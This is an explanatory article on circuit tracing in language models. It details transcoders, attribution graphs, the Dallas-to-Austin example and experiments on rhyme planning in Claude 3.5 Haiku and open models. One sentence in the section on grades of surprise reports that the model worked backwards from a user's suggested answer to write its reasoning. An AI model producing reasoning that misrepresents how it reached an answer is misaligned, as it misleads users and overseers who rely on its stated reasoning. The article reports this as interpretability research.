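# Unexpected mechanisms found by circuit tracing in production language models

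## How circuit tracing works, and what counts as an unexpected finding

Circuit tracing is a method for breaking down the computation a language model performs on a single piece of text. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain in human terms how a neural network turns input into output. It produces a diagram of the concepts active inside the model, with arrows showing how much each contributed to the next. Researchers then test the diagram by interfering with the model and observing what changes.

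Anthropic published the method on 27 March 2025 in two companion papers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the technique and applies it mostly to a small research model with 18 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024 and which was then its lightweight production model (a model offered to the public or to customers rather than built for research). In several case studies, the researchers found mechanisms they had not predicted. In one, the model's activity already contained candidate rhyme words before it had written the first word of the line.

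Besides abilities such as rhyming, a model can have dispositions, which are lasting tendencies to act in a certain way across situations, such as flattering its users or pursuing a concealed aim. Dispositions matter far more for safety. Whether the unexpected findings include any dispositions depends partly on what circuit tracing can detect and partly on what the researchers meant by "unexpected".

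### Inside a transformer

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the standard design for language models. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters such as a line break. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. The model outputs one token, adds it to the text and starts again.

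Each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between positions, so that the list at the word "is" can pick up something from "Dallas" earlier in the text. The attention pattern is how much each position draws from each earlier one. The other part, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, which each take a weighted sum of their inputs and put it through a nonlinear function that, roughly, lets large values through and holds small ones back.

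Both parts add their output to the running list of numbers and leave what was already there in place. Researchers call this running list the residual stream. For a list *x* entering a layer, the layer does two additions:

after attention: x′ = x + attention(x)

after the MLP: x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The residual stream at any depth is therefore the sum of everything that earlier parts of the model have added to it. Circuit tracing depends on this, because it means that one can in principle measure how much each part contributed.

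Researchers can't read a model's computation directly from its neurons, because a typical neuron is polysemantic, meaning that it becomes active on many apparently unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. Interpretability researchers therefore look for features. A feature is a direction in the model's internal activity, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons, that tends to be active for one recognisable concept, such as "Texas".

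### From transcoders to a replacement model

The standard tool for finding features has been the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a snapshot of the model's activity as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The snapshot shows which concepts are present at one point in the model, but not how the MLP got from one concept to the next. A feature before the MLP connects to a feature after it through many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and the strength of the connection depends on the input.

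In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda got around this with an idea that others had proposed but not explored. A transcoder imitates what an MLP layer does rather than describing its state. It takes the same input as the layer and is trained to give the same output, but it has many more units, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream, and a decoder vector, which is what it then adds to the stream. An early feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is the early feature's activation multiplied by the dot product of its decoder vector with the later feature's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every input, so only the activation depends on the text.

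Dunefsky and his co-authors trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, which was small compared with commercial systems even then. To check whether the features made sense to a human reader, they shuffled 50 random features from a transcoder with 50 from a sparse autoencoder on the same layer of a 410-million-parameter model, then judged each without knowing its origin. They found 41 of the transcoder's features interpretable and 38 of the autoencoder's.

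Anthropic's researchers changed the design in one respect. In their cross-layer transcoder, or CLT, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and of all later ones. If x(ℓ) is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the features there have activations

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

where E(ℓ) holds the encoder vectors and JumpReLU is a function that returns its input if the input exceeds a threshold and zero otherwise. The CLT's imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up contributions from the features of that layer and every earlier one:

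ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

where D holds the decoder vectors. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ(ℓ) and the real MLP output, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty levels off as an activation grows, so it bears mainly on how many features are active and less on how strongly.

The change shortens explanations. Models often repeat a piece of information across many layers to keep it strong, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a long chain of near-identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features when they used one transcoder per layer. The CLT collapsed these into features of the first layer. They acknowledge that the original model does have all those intermediate steps, so a diagram without them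 has a different causal structure.

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features and was trained on about 16 billion tokens of text. On average, about 235 features were active on each token. The normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%, so by that measure the features failed to capture about a fifth of the MLPs' output. Training such a transcoder takes a lot of compute, but the amount is not prohibitive for smaller models. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model, and about 3,844 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

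Once the CLT is trained, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with the CLT's features. The result, called the replacement model, keeps the original's attention layers, but its MLP computation now consists of units that a person can name. It is a rough copy. For the 18-layer research model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's in 50% of test cases, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. The reconstruction error for that model was about 11.5%, well below Haiku's.

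The replacement model gives a different output from the original half the time, so it does not reliably show why the original gave a particular answer. The researchers therefore build a corrected version, the local replacement model, for each prompt they study. They run the original on the prompt and record its attention patterns and its normalisation denominators, the numbers by which a transformer rescales the residual stream before each component uses it. They hold both fixed at those values in the local replacement model. Then, at every layer and token, they calculate the difference between the real MLP output and the CLT's version of it, and add that difference back as a constant, called an error node.

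Fixing the attention patterns and denominators removes every nonlinearity except the features' own thresholds, so one feature's influence on another can be calculated by simple multiplication. The error nodes add back whatever was missing, so the local replacement model's output matches the original's exactly. The match is therefore not evidence that the explanation is right. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but becomes less accurate away from that point.

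Holding attention fixed also means that the finished diagram shows what information attention carried between tokens, but not why the model attended to one token rather than another. Several of the method's known failures result from this gap.

### Drawing the attribution graph

The diagram itself is the attribution graph. It covers one prompt and one output token. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the candidate outputs. An arrow from a source to a target has a weight

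A = a · w

where *a* is the activation of the source feature on this prompt and *w* is the strength of the connection between the two, summed over every direct path from source to target. An error node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones. Its effect on other nodes is measurable, but neither its meaning nor its causes are.

An example with invented numbers, far smaller than anything in a real model, shows the arithmetic. Suppose the residual stream holds only two numbers per token and the normalisation denominator is 1. A "Dallas" feature in layer 5 has activation 3. For each unit of activation it adds (0.4, 0.1) to the stream at layer 5 and, being a cross-layer feature, another (0.2, 0.3) at layer 6. A "Texas" feature at the same token reads the stream in layer 7 with the encoder vector (1.0, 0.5). The strength of the connection is the sum of two dot products:

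w = (0.4 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 + 0.35 = 0.80

and the weight of the arrow is A = 3 × 0.80 = 2.4.

Suppose "Texas" also receives 0.9 from a "state" feature, 0.4 from an error node and −0.2 from an unrelated feature. With the 2.4 from "Dallas", its total input is 2.4 + 0.9 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 3.5. If its threshold is 1, it activates at 3.5, which is the value of *a* for every arrow leaving it. If "Dallas" were at an earlier token, its contribution would have to pass through attention. With a frozen attention weight of 0.5, and no other change in the transfer, the arrow's weight would be 1.2.

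Even a short prompt can produce millions of such arrows, so the researchers prune the graph. They calculate each arrow's share of the input to its target by dividing its absolute size by the total for all arrows entering that target. In the invented case the sizes add up to 3.9, so the share of "Dallas" in "Texas" is 2.4 / 3.9, or about 0.62. Shares multiply along a path. If "Texas" made up half of the input to the output "Austin", the path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin" would count for about 0.31. A node's influence is the sum of all its paths to the output, and one matrix operation computes it for the whole graph. The standard setting keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This threshold, which Ameisen and colleagues call arbitrary, typically reduces the number of nodes tenfold and the number of arrows by a factor of about 500.

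The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows. A researcher examines it in an interactive viewer, labels each feature based on the texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes, and groups features that play the same role into a supernode. One test prompt was an invented acronym, "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". Three of its features are active on the word "Digital", each for a different spelling or context. For this prompt, only the initial D matters, and all three promote the same later features, so they form one supernode.

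The researchers do the merging by hand because no automatic clustering method that they tried covered all the cases. This step relies most on their judgement, so someone who expects a certain mechanism could unintentionally choose groupings that seem to show it. Lindsey and colleagues partly guard against this by settling all labels and groupings before they run any test on the original model.

### Testing the graph in the original model

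A graph is mechanistically faithful if the circuit it traces is the one the original model uses. But the graph describes the local replacement model, and the original may reach the same output by another route. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it with interventions. They suppress, strengthen or swap features in the original model, usually a whole supernode at a time, let the model run on from there, and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

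To suppress a feature, the researchers usually set it to a negative multiple of its normal value, such as −2 times, because the output often doesn't shift much otherwise. In the invented example, setting "Dallas" to zero leaves "Texas" with 1.1 from its other inputs, so "Texas" stays faintly active. Setting "Dallas" to −6 brings that total to 1.1 − 4.8 = −3.7, and "Texas" switches off. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism and that the stronger push compensates for what they miss. They describe their choice of strengths as somewhat ad hoc.

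Only some successful predictions count as evidence. Suppose that a graph has feature A promoting feature B, B promoting C, and C promoting a word. Attention is held fixed during these tests, as it is when the graph is made, so the drop in B after suppressing A follows almost automatically from the way the researchers computed the arrow between them. The experiment tests the effects on C and on the word, which are not guaranteed in this way. Lindsey and colleagues put most weight on changes in the model's output, which are easy to interpret and don't depend on how the graph was drawn. The researchers typically try the intervention over a range of layers and report the largest effect, so a good result shows that the features can steer the output in the predicted direction, but doesn't show that the graph can predict the size of the effect.

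### The Dallas example

Lindsey and colleagues introduce the method with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Austin", with a probability of 98%. A person would answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. The model could do the same without writing down the middle step, or it could have stored the pairing of Dallas with Austin from similar sentences in its training data. The answer alone doesn't show which it did.

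The graph contains several groups of features. The first is active for the idea of a capital city, and its features are very general. One responds to words for "capital" in several languages, and another to a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong province. The second group, which forms the supernode "say a capital", promotes the names of capitals as output. The third responds to various topics related to Texas, but none of its features are tied to Dallas or Austin. One of them is usually active in texts about Texas law and government, which are irrelevant to the prompt, but here it adds to a general signal for the state. The last group promotes the word "Austin" itself. One of its features is most active on landmarks in central Texas, but the researchers classified it by the word it promotes rather than by the texts that activate it.

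The Dallas features, with some help from the word "state", activate the Texas features, while the word "capital" activates the "say a capital" features. Texas and "say a capital" together raise the probability of "Austin", both directly and through the "say Austin" features. Alongside this two-step route, there is an arrow from Dallas straight to "say Austin", bypassing Texas. Both possible explanations therefore hold, since the answer depends on an inferred state as well as a plain association.

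Interventions in the original model support the main parts of this explanation. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas and "say Austin" features became much less active, while "say a capital" stayed nearly as active as before. The model still produced state capitals, but for other states, with Albany at 34% and Sacramento at 33%. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" and "say Austin" features became much less active, while the Texas features changed little.

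The more telling test swaps one set of features for another. The researchers traced a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Then, in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The prompt still contained "Dallas", but the model now answered "Sacramento", with a probability of 97%. They repeated the swap with features from four other prompts. In every swap they held the Texas features at −2 times their normal value.

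| Features put in place of Texas | Prompt they came from | Strength | Most likely answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Oakland | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | Savannah | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | Vancouver | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| China | Shanghai | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | Thessaloniki | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

If the model had only a stored pairing of Dallas with Austin, swapping one state for another in the middle of the computation would not produce the other state's capital. The later part of the circuit evidently takes whatever place is in the middle position and supplies its capital, even for an empire that no longer exists. Places other than American states needed a much stronger intervention, and Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the circuit. The swaps don't show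 how much each of the two routes contributes in an ordinary run. Driving Texas below zero and setting California to double strength forces the route through the state to determine the answer, and that route's usual contribution relative to the shortcut could be smaller.

The two-step result was unsurprising. Other researchers had already found evidence that language models use explicit two-step recall in some cases and not in others, and Lindsey and colleagues had considered both the two-step route and the shortcut before they traced anything. They use the example because readers can check it against common sense. The method found a mechanism that people had good reason to expect, which is some reason to take its results seriously when people expected something else.

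### Three grades of surprise

Lindsey and colleagues ask whether their case studies revealed mechanisms they would not have guessed, and write, "Our subjective answer is yes". They had not preregistered any hypotheses, meaning they had not formally recorded their predictions before looking, and they made no blinded comparison. "Unexpected" here therefore relies on what the experts remember believing before they saw the results. Their account deserves some weight because they know the models well, and in places the paper names an initial hypothesis that the graph then contradicted. But people can misremember what they expected. A result may seem obvious once they have seen it, or more surprising as they retell it.

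A finding can surprise the team that makes it without being new to the field. Earlier work had already studied several of the abilities in the paper. It had found signs of look-ahead in a chess-playing network, for instance, and tentative signs of it in language models.

Within these limits the surprises differ in size, and it helps to keep three grades apart.

The largest kind of surprise is an unforeseen mechanism, one whose existence nobody foresaw. The standard example is the finding that the model planned its rhyme words in advance, because the team had expected it to improvise its way to the end of the line. Researchers who test only the hypotheses they already have would have missed such a mechanism, and Lindsey and colleagues rest much of their case for the method on that point. Simpler tools may be enough to check an existing hypothesis, such as a linear probe, a small classifier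 that detects whether a given concept is present in the model's activity. Arriving at the hypothesis is often the hard part, and Lindsey and colleagues expect it to get harder as models grow more capable. A transcoder finds its features without being told what to look for, so it can reveal things researchers had not thought of.

An unforeseen form is a less significant kind of unexpected finding, in which the researchers expected the mechanism but not the way it works. The Dallas prompt supplies two examples. Anyone would expect the word "capital" to matter, but not that the model would need a separate set of "say a capital" features as an intermediate step. And someone who looked for two-step reasoning and found it might well have stopped there and missed the shortcut running alongside. Some of these details matter, for example when they reveal two processes where one had seemed enough.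 But surprises of this kind are easy to find, because any circuit described in enough detail will contain something nobody had guessed. Lindsey and colleagues remove the most trivial cases by setting aside details that a computer could find by trying every option, such as the layer or token at which a step takes place.

The last kind of finding is the confirmed guess, where the researchers had a fairly clear idea of the answer and the graph supported it. Examples include the two-step route from Dallas to Austin and one of the paper's more unsettling results, in which the model worked backwards from a user's suggested answer to produce its written reasoning. The researchers say they had a clear guess about what they would find when they analysed those prompts. A confirmed guess can matter a great deal for safety, but it isn't evidence that the method finds things people had failed to imagine.

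One result can fall under two of these headings, as the Dallas example does, depending on how closely one looks. The grade also doesn't indicate how well the interventions support a finding, and a startling mechanism may have been tested less thoroughly than a dull one.

### How often the method gives an answer

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the figure is hard to estimate precisely, and "satisfying" is again their own judgment. When the method works, an experienced user may spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and have the overall picture within an hour or two, although follow-up tests can take longer. The prompts that fail are not a random sample, because the team had not scaled the method to prompts of more than about a hundred tokens, and it also does badly on reasoning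 that spans several sentences and on text unlike the transcoder's training data.

The researchers chose the published cases from the successful quarter of prompts because those cases had taught them something. They call the cases existence proofs and an undoubtedly biased sample, and say that even in these they have captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A well-tested case therefore establishes that a mechanism operated on the prompts in question, but not how often language models contain surprises. It also provides little evidence about prompts where the graph was unreadable. Long conversations, where a concealed aim would have the most opportunity to appear, were largely beyond what the method could handle at the time.

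## Case study: planning a rhyme before the line is written

The second line of a rhyming couplet must make sense and end with a word that rhymes with the last word of the first line. Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways Claude 3.5 Haiku might write such a line. It might improvise, writing most of the line without regard to the rhyme and only then looking for a last word that rhymes and fits the sentence so far. Or it might plan, choosing possible last words before starting the line and then writing the line so that one of them fits naturally at the end.

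In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, the researchers write that they "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". They expected it to improvise, which seems natural for a system trained to predict one word at a time. They thought they would find parallel paths for meaning and rhyme that met at the last word.

A transformer can keep a plan outside the text it has written. The activations it computes at one token stay available to every later token through attention, although the model never prints them. Some people had argued that a language model couldn't plan ahead. One commenter on LessWrong, in a thread whose title begins *The idea that ChatGPT is simply predicting the next word is*, reasoned that such a model has nowhere to keep a plan except in the text it has already written. The commenter was partly right,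 because the model computes those activations from the text alone and would arrive at the same plan if it read the same text afresh.

Others had suspected that language models look ahead to some degree. The forum post *Anticipation in LLMs* had used rhyming verse to raise the question, and its author doubted that guessing one plausible word after another could produce really good poetry. Lindsey and colleagues also cite experimental work on both sides. Jenner and colleagues had found that a chess-playing network represented good future moves and that these representations influenced its current move. In language models, researchers had sometimes been able to read upcoming words from the activity at earlier tokens, and had found that the line breaks between paragraphs carry information about the topics of later paragraphs. One study, however, had found no evidence of planning in small language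 models and only tentative signs of look-ahead in larger ones.

### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

The prompt consisted of the words "A rhyming couplet:", the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and a line break. Taking the most likely token at each step, Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and traced its connections backward. Important parts of the circuit were on the newline token, which marks the line break, before the second line had begun. If the line had been improvised, features for the rhyme and the meaning would have combined near its end to promote the word.

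The path starts at the "it" of "grab it". Features active there activate others that represent a rhyme with an "eet", "it" or "et" sound. These rhyme features activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", on the newline token. From there, arrows lead to a group of "say rabbit" features at the last position before the end of the line, which raise the probability of "rabbit". The full graph is messier and includes other groups that promote earlier sounds in the possible endings, such as the "ab" that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

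Lindsey and colleagues believe that the "rabbit" and "habit" features are ordinary features for those words rather than features specialized for planning. The model seems to represent a word it may write later in much the same way as a word it is reading. The features' presence on the newline also fits a pattern the team often saw, in which models store important information on punctuation and line breaks. Earlier work had found information about a text's sentiment stored on its commas.

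### Changing the planned word

The researchers then tested the graph by editing the features at the newline in Haiku itself. In one setting, they supplied the words "His hunger was like a starving" and the model only had to finish the line. In the other, the model wrote the whole second line, and the researchers estimated how often each last word appeared from 500 samples per experiment.

| Change at the newline | Most likely endings, with "His hunger was like a starving" in place | Most common last words, with the whole line rewritten |
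|---|---|---|
| None | rabbit 81%, habit 19% | habit 34%, it 34%, rabbit 22% |
| Suppress "rabbit" | habit 95%, rabbit 2% | it 44%, habit 26%, rabbit 2% |
| Suppress "rabbit" and "habit" | "crab, it" 7%, rat 6% | it 30%, no other word above 1% |
| Suppress both, inject "green" | green 17%, "gremlin green" 14%, "rat's green" 10% | green 73%, sheen 3% |
| Suppress the "it" rhyme | jaguar 35%, cobra 21% | blabber 5%, grabber 4% |
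| Suppress the "it" rhyme, inject an "ee" rhyme | chimpanzee 42%, flea 10% | glee 14%, see 5% |

When the start of the line is already written, the results closely match the graph. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model chose "habit". When they suppressed the rhyme features instead, activity in both the "rabbit" and "habit" features fell to less than a tenth of its normal level, as expected if the rhyme features drive them. The model then chose "jaguar" or "cobra", which fit the description of a starving animal but don't rhyme. With an "ee" rhyme, it chose "chimpanzee". So the model can still find an ending that makes sense without the rhyme, and meaning probably makes some separate contribution at the end of the line, as the team had expected.

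The "green" results differ sharply between the two settings. With six words already written, the researchers injected "green" at 15 times its maximum normal activation, and the model had to force the word in, producing phrases such as "gremlin green". When they injected it before the line was written, at only five times the maximum, the model ended the line on "green" 73% of the time, with lines such as "evaded the farmer, so youthful and green". The weaker injection worked better when the model had room to prepare for the word, which is hard to explain if the injection merely makes "green" more likely wherever it can fit.

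The model ends the line with "rabbit" when it takes the most likely token at every step, but only 22% of sampled lines end that way, fewer than end in "habit" or "it". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the share of lines ending in "habit", the other candidate they had traced, fell from 34% to 26%. The share ending in "it" rose to 44%, with lines such as "So with his beak, he quickly nabbed it". Endings in "it" hardly depend on the two traced words, since they still made up 30% of lines when both were suppressed. The "rabbit" and "habit" features therefore don't account for the endings of about a third of the model's normal second lines. The features for the "ab" sound may help produce these endings, because "nabbed it" and "stab it" match "grab it" on both syllables. Endings such as "blabber" and "grabber" keep the "ab" sound even after the "it" rhyme is gone.

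### Where the intervention works

The researchers next suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at each token in turn, and measured the probability that the line would end in "green". The intervention changed this probability only at the newline.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates three claims that this result combines: first, that the edit works at only one position; second, that this position is the newline, well before the rhyme, rather than the token next to it; and third, that features for the planned word are active there before the model writes the line. Only the second and third claims count as evidence of planning. The first would also be compatible with improvisation if the position came right before the last word, because the edit could then push "green" straight into the output.

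As Jacopin points out, an edit at the last token has a direct path to the output, while an edit at the newline has to reach it through attention. If the injected feature only promoted the word "green", it should have worked best at the end of the line, but in Haiku it had no effect there. A likely explanation is that the feature represents the idea of the word, and that the model needs separate "say" features, like those in the "rabbit" graph, to turn it into output. The suppression half of the test is less informative than the injection half because the "rabbit" and "habit" features are active only at the newline, so there was little for the researchers to suppress at other tokens.

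Lindsey and colleagues list steering strengths between 5 and 15 times in their diagrams of the other rhyme tests but none alongside the position test, so Jacopin's further objection that the original paper documents no steering strength is not quite fair. The position test also used only one poem and one hand-picked "green" feature. Jacopin's experiments on much smaller models showed that the choice of feature can change the size of an effect by four orders of magnitude.

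Lindsey and colleagues tested this more broadly on 25 randomly sampled poems by injecting either "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither rhymes with "light". The part of the circuit that writes the line evidently uses whatever word is in the planning position, even one that breaks the rhyme, much as the later part of the Dallas circuit supplied the capital of whatever place the researchers put in.

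The researchers list a line ending in "timid hare" as a success for "rabbit". Either they counted loosely or they included the pair because its "green" version had worked. The substitution of "hare" suggests that the feature represents a meaning as well as a particular word. The 70% also measures how often an injected word can determine how a line ends, not how often Haiku plans without intervention.

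### Why the word "like" matters

Lindsey and colleagues drew a second graph, for the word "like", which comes three words before "rabbit", to check whether the planned rhyme affected the words leading up to it. A model could choose a rhyme early but not use it until the last word, in which case the plan would not help it write the words in between.

The rhyme places no constraint on "like", but the "rabbit" features at the newline also appear in this graph. They activate a group of features that normally precede a comparison ending in a noun, such as "like a …", and these promote "like". An improvising model would choose "like" because it follows well from "His hunger was", without any influence from a feature for the end of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" with "His hunger was" already in place, the model continued with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit".

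The new continuation fits its ending. Hunger can resemble a starving rabbit, so a comparison using "like" leads easily to "rabbit". The model no longer needs "like" when the line ends in "habit", because hunger can itself be a habit. In each case, the planned final word influences the words the model writes before it. Lindsey and colleagues call this backward planning, and they count the model's reasoning from a user's suggested answer as a second case. They call the earlier step, in which the model works out possible endings from the first line, forward planning.

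The choice between "a" and "an" is a smaller example of the same dependence. The article has to suit the noun, so a model that chooses it correctly must already have some representation of what the noun will be. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* reports that some models have a feature for a coming word such as "accountant", and that this feature makes them write "an" rather than "a" before it. When the researchers removed such features, the output changed.

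The change to "like" could have a less interesting explanation, which is that a feature for "rabbit" simply makes rabbits a topic. Since the poem is about a carrot, that topic might lead the model to produce an animal comparison without aiming at any last word. Removing the topic would then remove the comparison too. Some of the sampled lines fit this reading. With "green" injected, one line that didn't end in "green" still described an "orange-green sheen".

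Other lines are hard to explain by topic alone. After the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model could still write about the animal, as in "The rabbit knew he really craved it", but the share of lines ending in "rabbit" dropped from 22% to 2%. The position of "green" in the rewritten lines is even harder to explain by topic, because a topic word could appear anywhere in a line, and "green" was the last word 73% of the time. The "rabbit" feature probably has some effect on the line's subject matter, but its effect on the ending is larger.

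### A plan or a prediction

Some people accept all of these results but still think "plan" is too strong a word. The writer Sloan argues in *Winter Garden* that planning ahead is entirely consistent with mastering next-token prediction, because nobody can sensibly choose a token without a good idea of what might follow. This is a persuasive explanation of why the mechanism exists. Human poets plan their rhymes, so a model trained to predict their text predicts the middle of a line better if it has worked out the likely end. But the explanation leaves open whether Haiku's "rabbit" feature only forecasts the model's output or helps shape it.

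*Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activity, and describes what it found at the newline as a "planning-compatible representation". The cautious wording is justified because a classifier can succeed when the information is present, even if the model doesn't use it, so this method can't settle whether the model is planning.

Lindsey and colleagues give two reasons for thinking that Haiku does more than predict its own output. The model represents several possible endings at once, and steering it towards one changes what it writes. The first reason is weak on its own. Two active candidates show that the model had not settled on an ending by the newline, but any good predictor of an uncertain line would also represent more than one, just as a weather forecast can give probabilities for two outcomes.

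The effect of editing Haiku's "rabbit" feature is much better evidence, because the edit changes the line itself. Haiku's prediction of the ending influences the words that lead there, so the prediction functions as a plan. This makes the two candidate endings more important than they first seemed, since "starving rabbit" and "powerful habit" need different words before them and each candidate can direct the line to its own ending.

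Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, turn this idea into a formal test. Suppose that a model is about to write a token yₙ and will later write another token yₘ. It is planning for yₘ if a single feature at an earlier position satisfies two conditions:

- **Future-token encoding.** When the researchers convert the feature's output direction directly into scores for the vocabulary, yₘ is among the top few tokens.
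- **Precursor influence.** When they subtract that direction and let the model write on, yₙ changes, at least one token between yₙ and yₘ changes, and yₘ disappears from the text.

A feature that points to yₘ but affects the output only when yₘ is written counts as improvisation. Haiku's couplet matches the second condition well, with "like" as yₙ and "rabbit" as yₘ. After suppression, "like" becomes "a", "starving" becomes "powerful", and "rabbit" disappears. Nainani and colleagues built their definition around this example, so the match is not independent support. They also answer "can't say" when the later word already appears in the prompt or when the edit produces nonsense. The couplet's many endings in "it" would fall under the first exception, since the model could be copying the "it" of "grab it", and "gremlin green" comes close to the second.

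The test's standard for planning is modest. People often mean more by the word, such as comparing options against an aim, committing to one and revising it if things go badly. None of the rhyme experiments shows Haiku doing this. Lindsey and colleagues call "rabbit" the model's preferred plan, but the sampled endings make that doubtful, and the choice may well depend on which words the model happens to produce first. They also ask how a model could represent a more complex plan, since it can hardly have a ready-made feature for each one. "Plan" fairly describes what they found if it means an expected ending that guides the words before it.

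### How widely the finding applies

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the other half, their transcoder may have missed the planning because it lacked features for those words, or Haiku may have improvised, as the team had originally expected. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

As in its other case studies, "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" claims planning only for the examples it shows, though it says planning is likely more widespread in poems. Anthropic's public summary is less careful, stating that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead". In the traced couplet, the distance was seven words, from the line break to the end of a single line. The result also does not necessarily hold for other models. Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B,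 a small open model, and found that it improvised.

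## Tests of rhyme planning on open models

Researchers outside Anthropic don't have access to Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), so they have looked for rhyme planning in open models, whose weights anyone can download. They can record an open model's activity on a poem, change that activity and see what the model writes. Four studies from 2026 tested rhyming this way on models with 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

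Studies of rhyme planning in open models reach conclusions that look contradictory. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call planning a universal mechanism, present in models as small as 1 billion parameters. Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the newline in four small models. *Where's the Plan?* reports that only one of 14 models uses the newline.

The studies conflict partly because they measure different things. Information about a rhyme can be present at the newline without affecting the text, it can determine only the last word, or it can also influence the words leading up to the rhyme, as when Haiku's "rabbit" feature led the model to write "like". Only the third effect distinguishes planning a line from improvising it while remembering how the first line ended.

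### Reading a rhyme at the newline

*Where's the Plan?* covers models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, cut off the second lines and let each model write its own. They trained linear probes on 1,000 of the results and tested them on the other 200. A probe takes the list of numbers *h* at one token and one layer and computes

softmax(W h + b)

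which gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Training adjusts W and b to predict the rhyme word the model will write.

That word comes about eight tokens after the newline on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the newline probes did far better. In the larger models they also beat probes placed on the first word of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme. This advantage grew from 0.11 in Gemma-3-1B to 0.38 in Gemma-3-27B. In the other two families it was clearly above zero only in the largest models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

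A probe may be able to predict a rhyme from a large model's activations at the newline even if the model has not planned the rhyme there. Attention may copy information about the preceding word into the newline whether or not later computation uses it. If the first line ended in "fright", a probe that can detect "fright" can predict "night", because it learned in training which rhymes the model tends to write.

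The structure of a transformer shows what else has to happen before the information matters. Suppose that the activity at the newline is h = h₀ + r, where r is the part that depends on the rhyme. Later tokens can only get at it through attention. An attention head (one of the separate units that make up an attention layer) adds to a later token

α V h = α V h₀ + α V r

where α is how strongly the later token attends to the newline and V is a matrix that selects what the head copies. The probe reads r directly. The model's text depends on α V r, which is zero if no later token attends to the newline, or if the heads that do attend to it discard r. A perfect probe is compatible with either. To find out whether the model uses r, one has to change r and see whether the text changes.

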